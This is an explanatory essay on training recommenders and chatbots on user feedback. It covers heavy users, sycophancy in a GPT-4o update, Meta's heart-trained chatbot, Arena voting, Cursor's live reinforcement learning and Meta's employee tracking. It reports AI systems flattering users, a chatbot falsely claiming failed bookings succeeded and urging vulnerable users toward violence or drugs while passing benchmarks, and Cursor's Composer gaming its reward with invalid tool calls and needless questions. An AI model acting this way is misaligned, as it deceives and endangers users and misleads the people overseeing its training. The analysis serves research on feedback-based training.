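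Activity is not always so concentrated. *Behind the screen* examines 4,476 shares of popular posts by Romanian parties during the 2024 European election campaign. Accounts that shared at least four times made 23.2% of these shares, so less active accounts did most of the sharing. The sample included only the shares that the researchers could see, about 7% of the posts' total.

Working with Meta, Guess, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) used platform data to directly measure the reach of 49 deceptive networks, groups of accounts that concealed who was behind them, during the 2020 US elections. The networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of the platform's active US adults. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, and two of those three appeared to be using politics to make money. The result is weak evidence about sincere heavy users, because these networks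 were organised to deceive, but it shows that a few operators can reach a large audience.

### When engagement misrepresents the user's own wishes

Even if an engagement-ranked feed weighted every user equally, it would not match what people want, because people also interact with posts they would prefer not to see. Milli and colleagues tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown each participant, and also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

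The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 of that feed's standard deviation. For political tweets, the difference was 0.75 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices were also more hostile towards the other political side and left participants feeling worse about that side.

Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the chronological ones overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but liked its political tweets less, by 0.18. In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking, so for political content, the ranking that increased time spent was not the one participants said they preferred.

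The study compared two feeds for the same person, so it cannot show how much of the anger came from heavy users' data and how much from the participant's own habits. *Can Few Lines of Code Change Society?* (2023) examines who gains influence, using a simulation of Twitter calibrated on political activists' tweets. In the simulation, a recommender that only maximises engagement concentrates influence in the most toxic users, who are not necessarily the most active. Activists are not typical users, so the effect may differ in size for other users.

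Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side remained about as common. The feed could only draw on about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might do better. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

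### How a feedback loop can wear away a minority's tastes

A recommender chooses what people see, records how they respond, and trains on those responses. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated this loop with a million film ratings from 6,040 people. Women made up 28% of the users and supplied 25% of the ratings. The simulation repeated the same steps 20 times:

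1. Train a recommender on the current ratings and have it produce a list of films for each user.
2. Pick a film from the list, with films near the top more likely to be chosen.
3. Estimate the rating that the user would give, and add it to the user's record.

The process favours popular films because each round adds more of them to the data. Suppose the recommended films have θ more viewers on average than the films already in the data. If the data contain D ratings and the round adds K more, the average popularity rises by

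K × θ / (D + K)

With 1,000 existing ratings, 100 new ones and a θ of 20, the average rises by 1.8 viewers, and the next round starts from that higher average.

All three of the tested algorithms increasingly recommended popular films. Men's and women's records grew more alike, mostly because the women's records moved towards the average of the whole population, which men had dominated from the start. The women's records also drifted further from their original mix of genres than the men's did. Although nobody's actual taste changed in the simulation, a system relying on these records would have registered a change in the women's tastes and had less and less evidence of what they originally liked.

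The average man had supplied 174 ratings and the average woman 144, so the men's influence came more from there being more of them than from heavy use. The same loop could favour heavy users, whose choices also make up a large part of the data, but this experiment did not test that.

The simulated users also could not resist the recommendations, because they chose films according to their position on the list and never found one elsewhere. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) let some simulated users favour or avoid popular items, and found that how popularity bias developed depended strongly on these preferences. A feedback loop therefore does not necessarily erase a minority's tastes, especially if people in that minority keep choosing what they like and the system keeps offering it.

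### Heavy users who improve everyone's recommendations

Some heavy users are a great help to other people. In *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026) studied three public datasets of location check-ins, business reviews and book reviews. They defined "power" users as those more active than the median, and "niche" users as those who chose less popular items than the median user did. Power-niche users, who met both conditions, made up about a quarter of the people and supplied 38–45% of the interactions.

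To measure the value of each group's data, the researchers took a random fifth of all users. They trained one model on those users' data alone and another on the same data plus a sample from one group. They hid some of each person's choices from both models and compared the models' recall, the share of those hidden choices that appeared among the recommendations. In all three datasets, adding power-niche users improved overall recall more than adding any other group. It raised recall for niche users by up to 10%.

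The comparison added equal numbers of people from each group, so the power users brought far more data than the light users. In the check-in dataset, power users with niche tastes averaged about four times as many interactions as light users with niche tastes. But power users with mainstream tastes had nearly as many interactions as those with niche tastes and helped less. Niche tastes therefore seem to matter as well as activity, probably because the system already has plenty of data on popular items and very little on obscure ones.

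The researchers then built a training method, PAIR, that lets a developer adjust the influence of active users and rare items separately. For each user u, training takes an item i that the user chose and an item j that the user did not, and pushes i's predicted score, ŷ(u,i), above j's. It reduces

−Σ d(u)^α × average of [d(i)^(−β) × ln σ(ŷ(u,i) − ŷ(u,j))]

where the sum is over users, d(u) is the user's number of interactions, d(i) is the number of people who chose item i, and σ is the S-shaped function used in reward models. With α at 1, a user with 1,500 interactions has a hundred times the weight of a user with 15. At 0.5 the ratio is ten, and at 0 they count equally. With β at 0.5, each choice of an item that 100 people chose counts ten times as much as a choice of one that 10,000 people chose.

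The researchers chose the values of α and β that gave the best recall on data held back for tuning. PAIR raised recall by an average of 20.1% with matrix factorisation, a simple model that represents each user and item as a list of numbers. With LightGCN, a more powerful neural network, the average gain was 1.2%, and recall fell slightly on one dataset.

Much of the larger gain came from favouring rare items. With matrix factorisation on the check-in data, PAIR scored the same as a method that gives rare items extra weight but treats all users equally. On the business reviews, that method did slightly better than PAIR. The results are good evidence that power-niche users' data are valuable, but weaker evidence that developers should give those users extra weight for being active. All the tests used past behaviour, so they show that the models predicted people's choices better, not that people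 were happier with the recommendations.

These power users were also much less extreme than Facebook's superusers. They were the more active half of all users, whereas Hindman, Lubin and Davis described the top few per cent.

A more important difference is whether the system uses the activity to learn which things go together or to estimate how many people want them. Heavy users help in the first case and do harm in the second. If a devoted reader of Icelandic crime novels reviews two obscure books, a recommender can learn that they appeal to the same people and suggest one to someone who enjoyed the other. This rarely affects someone who only reads cookbooks. But if a feed treats the same reader's hundred comments as a sign that a post is popular, it may show the post to people who have no interest in crime novels.

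The effort an activity takes and people's reasons for doing it also matter. Reviewing an obscure book usually means having read it, while pasting "yes" under dozens of posts takes a minute and may be an attempt to manipulate the ranking. A developer can't always tell sincere enthusiasm from manipulation, but it can check whether a group's data improve the results for a random sample of other users, as Liu and colleagues did. Facebook could have examined the Girl Scout objection similarly, by showing heavily shared posts to randomly chosen light users and asking whether they wanted more of them. A short A/B test that counted clicks would have been a poor substitute, because heavy users would have been overrepresented and an infuriating post could have scored well.

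## What happens when a chatbot is trained on the reactions of the few users who react?

Meta's heart experiment shows in detail how training on users' reactions changed one chatbot. Han and colleagues compared three versions that differed only in the weight given to the heart score, and reported the side effects as well as the gains.

### What the heart score learned

The team chose hearts partly because users who gave them tended to come back. When hearts made up 10 percentage points more of a new user's first-day reactions, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These differences are modest, since if 20% of users normally stayed, 8% higher odds would mean about 21%. They are also differences between users rather than between answers. Someone who enjoys talking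 to a chatbot is likely to leave hearts and to return, even if no particular answer caused either.

A random million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts. By raising their share to a tenth, the team gave the reward model 100,000, about as many as Meta would find in 100 million ordinary messages. If the team drew at random from the messages with hearts and from those without, this multiplies the predicted odds of a heart by the same factor for every answer:

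(0.1 / 0.9) ÷ (0.001 / 0.999) ≈ 111

The ranking of the answers therefore stays the same. Oversampling makes a rare reaction easier to learn from, but the extra hearts still come from the kinds of users who give hearts and the kinds of conversations in which they give them.

The reward model predicted hearts well. Given two unseen answers, one with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and that many of the answers it scored highest were emotional messages or farewells. It also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward refusals. The team tried to filter out such examples, saw little improvement, and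 relied on the separate safety reward instead.

### What changed in the answers

| | No heart score | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. Those percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model's scores have no natural zero, so the gaps between scores are more informative. If the Bradley–Terry formula applies to these averages, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer to the most heart-trained version's answer about 56% of the time. For the version with the smaller heart weight, the figure is 52%. The loss is moderate, and it reflects annotators' idea of helpfulness, which users may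 not share.

The trained model also learned to say goodbye, which is harder to defend. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often left one as they finished a conversation. In one example, the model answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been and wishing the user a good day. In another, a user typed gibberish and the model said goodbye again and again.

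Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. This could matter when someone asks whether two medicines are safe together but forgets to mention the dose. The researchers reported visible reward hacking only in the version with the larger heart weight, but the version with the smaller weight, besides asking fewer questions, nearly tripled its use of "bye".

Meta's team had anticipated that training might make answers longer. They checked that the heart score depended little on length, and the average length changed by no more than 2%. They had no similar check for farewells. For future versions, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would raise an answer's score only where it made sense.

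### Do hearts represent Meta's users?

Han and colleagues present their method as a way to align a chatbot with real users instead of annotators. They have a point, because a person who leaves a heart had an actual reason to use the chatbot, while an annotator has to imagine one. They also acknowledge that hearts are only a proxy for satisfaction. But they do not report how many people left the 100,000 hearts in the training data or the hearts in the live test, and they do not give separate results for users who never leave any.

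The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where hearts were already common. With a million prompts per version, the 28% rise amounts to 280 extra hearts, all of which could have come from a few dozen users.

Some users may have left many hearts, which would also make the significance test less reliable. The test assumes that prompts are independent, but one person may send hundreds. Assuming independence, the 9.7% gain is 2.1 standard errors from zero and the 28% gain is 5.9. The usual threshold for significance is about 2.

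Suppose instead that everyone who left any hearts left exactly k. Chance then determines which version receives each person's whole batch, and the standard error grows by a factor of √k. With k at 2, the 9.7% gain is only 1.5 standard errors from zero, which could easily be luck. The 28% gain stays significant until k reaches about 9. When people leave different numbers of hearts, the same calculation works with

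k = Σm² / Σm

where m is the number of hearts each person left. A few enthusiasts can make k large. If 400 people left one heart each and 20 people left 30 each, k would be about 18, and even the 28% gain would fall short of significance.

That example is invented, but the 28% gain is probably real. The version with the larger heart weight received more hearts, as the reward model predicted. However, the gain is evidence only of what people who leave hearts prefer.

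### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, including the extra reward based on thumbs ratings. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, encouraged anger and impulsive decisions, and reinforced negative emotions.

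Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' doubts and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

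By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI measures such tests by thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should get more of them whether it has become more useful or more flattering. The expert testers used a different standard, so OpenAI could learn something from their unease that it could not learn from more user ratings.

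It is less certain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward, which would isolate the effect of the ratings. It also has not said what share of users left ratings or how many each person left.

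OpenAI's shorter account from earlier the same week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities, because one default could not suit all 500 million weekly users. The effect of the first promise depends on how OpenAI measures long-term satisfaction, since a flattering chatbot could score very well if the measure is return visits.

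In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers who want to give direct feedback. Volunteers may write more useful comments than users who only click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they are an even more self-selected group.

Developers have not abandoned these signals. In the July 2025 version of their paper, Han and colleagues still recommended training on carefully weighted user reactions, and listed retention and trust as signals to explore next. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian trade-press article from October 2026, reports that OpenAI increasingly emphasises having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong. OpenAI could pursue that goal while still using thumbs ratings.

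### Can users tell when a chatbot is flattering them?

A thumbs-down helps only if users notice the problem. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students with little experience of machine learning to fix two faulty programs with a chatbot's help. The chatbot agreed with the students' misconceptions on one program and corrected them on the other. The students did significantly worse with the agreeable chatbot, but 71% noticed no difference between the two, and the students rated both as equally helpful and reliable. The study is small and covers one kind of task, but it describes a case in which ratings would have missed the harm even if every user gave them.

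Some users notice when a chatbot flatters them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on posts and comments by about 54,000 people in Reddit's ChatGPT forum during the second half of 2025. Users described catching flattery by asking another chatbot the same question or by proposing a deliberately bad idea. One found that ChatGPT supported every suggestion for a startup, however weak.

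Other users wanted affirmation, including people who were isolated, dealing with trauma or struggling with their mental health. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to remove sycophancy entirely. Reddit posters are also an unusually vocal group, and a response that felt supportive may not have helped. Still, their accounts suggest why a lonely person might sincerely give a heart to a warm answer that could harm someone who wants a business plan checked. A single heart score combines reactions from both situations.

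### When a model can recognise the people it can exploit

A chatbot that can tell its users apart could treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some people reward harmful answers. They used simulated users and repeated the same steps:

1. A small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, talks with simulated users.
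2. Another language model plays the users and gives the conversations good or bad ratings.
3. Training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely and answers like the poorly rated ones less likely.
4. The updated chatbot starts new conversations.

The training method, KTO, can learn from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and does not need preference pairs. The researchers used it in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

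The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the chatbot learned to encourage violence or drug use when the user wanted approval. In the booking setting, the user could not see that the booking tool had failed and disliked being told, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In the political setting, it agreed with users' views, however extreme.

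These first experiments assumed that every user would reward bad behaviour. In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable, describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when vulnerable users were just 2% of the population, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

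The result is surprising if one thinks of feedback as a vote, in which 2% should lose. But this chatbot could give each group a different answer. Its average reward was

0.98 × reward from ordinary users + 0.02 × reward from vulnerable users

If the chatbot cannot tell the groups apart, it has to answer everyone the same way, and the ordinary users' preferences dominate. If it can, it maximises the total rating by giving each group the answers that group rates highest. Vulnerable users' small share of the population may slow the learning, but their best-rated answer is the same whether they make up 2% of the population or half of it.

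Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the data, but it made the model look better on public safety benchmarks.

The researchers then had a stronger model check the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tested several versions, including one that used a written set of principles, one that scored harm from 1 to 5, and one that trained the chatbot against the harmful conversations instead of discarding them. The filters often helped, but no version was consistently the best. In the booking setting, a filter stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.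 The stronger model was worse at recognising this subtler behaviour.

Ordinary benchmarks also failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on sycophancy and toxicity. An average can hide this kind of harm in a live product too. If a chatbot gave harmful answers half the time to 2% of its users and never to anyone else, its overall rate of harmful answers would be only 1%.

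These experiments give good evidence that a model can learn to find and exploit a weakness in user feedback, but almost none about how many real people give feedback with such a weakness. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful answers, and they acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. Real users also rate answers far less often than the simulated users did. The effect also appeared in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but all of them are much weaker than current chatbots.

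Some evidence from real people is consistent with this. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human annotators about whether answers to factual and programming questions were correct. But those annotators were paid to judge answers, so the study does not test whether a chatbot would single out vulnerable users. No manipulation of this kind was reported in the versions Meta trained on heart reactions, but their overall scores could not have ruled it out.

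### What people reveal in their follow-up messages

Researchers who study feedback in follow-up messages often use two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Neither group is a random sample of chatbot users, and Arena visitors are often testing the models rather than using them for a task.

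*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Hearts therefore capture approval that people seldom write down, while the opinions in follow-up messages are mostly complaints. A developer that trained only on hearts would learn from different moments than one that trained only on follow-up messages, even if the users were the same.

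Researchers disagree about what counts as feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 first follow-ups. They counted any rephrased request or request for missing information as negative feedback. Peng and colleagues treated a relevant follow-up question as a mild sign of approval. A request for more detail about a recipe could therefore be labelled negative in one dataset and positive in the other.

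Praise can also mislead a model trained on it. Liu and colleagues found that the prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random prompts in both collections. In the examples they read, users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. Many of these users in the Arena logs were attempting jailbreaks and used praise to encourage the model to continue. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were better on average than the others, which suggests that many people there were responding to good answers to difficult requests.

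A few such reactions can have a large effect. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 of about 186,000 training examples (0.3%) in which a user had complained about a justified refusal. Without the corrections, their reward model was too permissive and scored the refusal higher for only 29% of test prompts that called for one. With them, that figure rose to 90%, but the model became too cautious on harmless prompts, where the share for which it scored a helpful answer higher fell from 97% to 72%.

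Despite this noise, follow-up messages contain useful information. Peng and colleagues used them to build a reward model, which did better than several much larger models trained on preference pairs at choosing correct answers over answers with a more attractive style. Training a chatbot with it raised the chatbot's average score on six benchmarks from 58.1 to 62.6, while an established reward model raised it to 60.4.

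In a comparison of equal-sized datasets, reward models trained on feedback from ten times as many people consistently did better. This is direct evidence that the number of contributors matters separately from the amount of feedback. It does not show that the larger group represented chatbot users in general, because everyone in it had chosen to use the same free service.

Liu and colleagues got less encouraging results when they had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, then trained two small models on the rewrites. Using the content of the complaint often helped on short questions but hurt on longer, more complex ones. One model scored 31.8 after training on rewrites that used WildChat complaints, compared with 56.2 after training on the stronger model's fresh answers to random prompts. One possible reason is that training on these rewrites led the model to guess at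 unstated wishes, which is unhelpful when the instructions are already clear.

### Who votes on public comparison sites?

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, collects votes more systematically. A visitor writes a prompt, sees answers from two models, and can choose the better one, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Its rankings have influenced the press and the AI industry, and developers can use the votes as training data.

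By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). But some users voted far more often. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of nearly 1.3 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, averaging about 28 times as many each as the others. That is a large share, though smaller than the top 1%'s share of activity on public Facebook pages. The identifiers come from network addresses, so people sharing an office could be counted as one voter, and one person could be counted as several.

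Published summaries can make it hard to judge how concentrated votes are among a few users. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a similar site for comparing AI-generated 3D models, with 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, and reports that a few "super voters" do not dominate. Half of the users cast eight votes or fewer, and only 3.7% cast more than 50. But given those figures, that 3.7% could have cast an eighth of all votes or nearly two thirds. The share of votes cast by the most active users would be more informative.

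Little is known about who the voters are. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) points out that the votes come from people who chose to visit Arena and then chose to vote. France's public comparison site has similar self-selection, according to *compar:IA* (2026). Its users tend to be interested in AI or digital tools already, and outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. They may also write short prompts to test the models instead of asking for help with real tasks.

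The languages used on Arena give one clue about who votes there. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and every other language was below 2%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) reports that the four most common languages in votes from April to July 2025 were English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. Spanish and Hindi have many times more speakers than Polish, so the site's popularity in particular communities evidently affects who votes.

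These voters disagree about what makes a good answer. Fradkin and colleagues used Arena votes to estimate individual tastes in accuracy, length and formatting. Accuracy mattered most on average, but for 53% of users the best single model differed from the average user's. Giving each user their own best model would win only 55% of comparisons with the average user's best model, so for many people the difference was small. Matching each answer to both the user and the prompt raised the predicted win rate to 65%.

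The same people also change their standards. Chen and colleagues looked only at models whose versions had stayed fixed and found that, for the same pair of models, the share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared among votes from the same identifier, and it barely changed when the researchers removed the most active 1%. During 2024, voters who did choose an answer picked the stronger model as often as before.

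This matters for thumbs ratings, which are closer to judging one answer good or bad than to choosing between two. If users become harder to please, a thumbs-down from 2024 means something different from one in 2023. Experienced voters were also harsher than new ones in the same month, so an unchanged model could look worse if regulars dominate the pool. Developers can reduce this problem by comparing answers side by side or keeping an old model in the test as a reference.

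Careless votes are another source of error. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) simulated voters who did not care which answer won. When these voters cast 10% of the votes, two of the three models examined moved five places in the ranking. Careless votes are hard to remove because they look much like honest votes between two equally good answers.

Developers have adapted to Arena's voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would typically be about two standard deviations above their true average. Even without chance errors, the top scorer would be the version Arena's voters like best, which the company's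 own customers may not prefer.

Companies also received very different amounts of the voters' data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth, while 83 open-weight models together got less than a third. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard takes its prompts from Arena, so the experiment shows how much a model can gain by learning what Arena's voters ask for, but not whether anyone else would find it more useful. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about how rarely the site showed its models.

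## What happens when workers' choices train tools that serve other people?

A user who gives a chatbot's answer a heart is reacting to something written for her, but frontline workers often react on behalf of someone else, such as a patient, a child at risk, or the people who will use a programmer's software. Developers who train on these workers' choices get feedback from people who know the job well. However, the tool learns what the workers accept or decide, and other people bear most of the consequences.

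### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its Composer model on programmers' reactions as they work. Composer is a coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a request. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text or code) from programmers' interactions with the current version, and converts their responses into rewards.
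2. Training adjusts the model to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.
3. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests to check that it has not become worse.
4. If the results are good, the new version goes live and the cycle starts again.

Coding agents mostly train in simulated environments, which simulate computers well but programmers poorly. Live training uses real programmers instead. Because its training cycle is short, rewards apply to what the current model does, not what an older version did. Each batch covers only a few hours, so it probably overrepresents time zones where people are at work, although later batches may balance this out.

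Cursor reports that in A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These are small changes. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied message before, about 9.7% would now. Cursor does not give the number of users or a margin of error. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased some programmers whatever they thought of the code.

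The loop also produced two kinds of reward hacking. In one, Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, such as a garbled command to open a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided the bad reward for failing. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 1, a task with success probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1. That is negative when p is below one half, so an invalid call, which earns 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

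In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never made asking more of them less attractive than editing, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this and changed the reward. By contrast, Meta's chatbots, which were trained on heart reactions, had asked fewer follow-up questions. In both cases, the reward for a question depended on how the developer scored a lack of reaction and had little to do with whether the question was needed.

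Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in live training, because real users trying to get something done will object. This is persuasive for needless questions, which annoy the programmer, but less so for code that satisfies the programmer and causes trouble for someone else, because the person harmed does not give the feedback.

### What a programmer's acceptance leaves out

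Cursor had already used live training for Tab, a simpler model that suggests the programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a model that should make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

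0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps to other parts of the code. Doing nothing earns zero here by design, and this is harmless because the programmer simply carries on typing. With Composer, the same zero was a mistake because the programmer had asked for something to be done.

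The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, for example, the number they rejected would fall from 75 to 54. Acceptance is a good measure of this benefit because the programmer who rejects a suggestion is also the one it interrupted.

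Acceptance is a weaker measure of the code's quality. Suppose a programmer at a pharmacy chain accepts code that calculates when patients can refill their prescriptions. The code passes her tests but gives the wrong date for anyone who changed dose halfway through the month. She is satisfied, the edit stays, and Composer gets a good reward. Patients discover the error weeks later, and another programmer has to find its cause in code that neither programmer wrote.

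Whether an edit persists is a better measure of its quality than whether the programmer first accepts it, since she or a colleague may later remove bad code. But code can also persist because nobody understands it well enough to change it. Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, long before most maintenance problems appear. Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks, so programmers will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Their feedback should then catch pieces of code that do not fit together, but still not errors that take weeks to surface.

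A developer could trace later bug reports and security fixes back to the edits that caused them, and lower the reward for similar edits. But by the time a fault appears, Cursor may have replaced the model hundreds of times, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on an older version's behaviour is harder and increases the risk of over-optimisation. Such slow evidence may be more useful in the tests that decide whether a new version can go live.

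### Meta's attempt to record its employees

Cursor learns from reactions to a model's work, whereas Meta began a programme in April 2026 to use its employees' own actions at work as examples for a model to copy. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools*, describes software on US employees' computers that would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in a list of work apps and websites. Meta wanted to build agents that could operate a computer, and said its models struggled with basics such as dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. A memo told staff they could help just by doing their daily work.

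Meta employees could not opt out of tracking on their work laptops, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta excluded its staff in Europe, where privacy and labour laws prevent such tracking. In an internal memo, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents would do most of the work and employees would guide and check them. That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

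More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against Meta's employee tracking programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were training their replacements. At the start of June, Meta let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026). Later that month, it stopped the programme because the collected data, which included private conversations, had become visible to the whole company, according to Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026).

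In mid-September the programme was still suspended. Meta had not cancelled it and indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said how it used the recordings or whether it trained any model on them, so there is no evidence yet of what a model would learn from them.

A model could learn to use a dropdown menu from almost anyone's clicks. For harder tasks, it matters more whose work Meta records. The people who use the finished agent may have older software than employees of a technology company, or work less confidently. The privacy protections, however justified, would also change the data. If employees pause the recording whenever they handle bank details or medical forms, the recordings will include few examples of the tasks in which the agent's mistakes could do the most harm. Employees who expect the agent to replace them also have little reason to demonstrate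 their best methods.

### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

The gap between the worker and the person the tool serves is wider when the worker makes decisions about that person. Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (healthy) to 4 (severe) on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. A tool trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would also miss whatever the scale misses, including causes of pain that are more common in other groups.

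*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses as its case study a model that Pierson and colleagues published in 2021 to reduce health disparities. They trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient reported in that knee, rather than the grade a radiologist gave it. The data came from 4,172 people in the United States who had or were at high risk of knee osteoarthritis. The team developed the model on about 25,000 observations from 2,877 of them and tested it on about 11,300 from the other 1,295.

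Black patients reported worse pain than other patients, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. If their knees were simply more damaged, the gap should shrink when one compares patients with equally severe disease:

share of the gap explained = 1 − (gap at equal severity / original gap)

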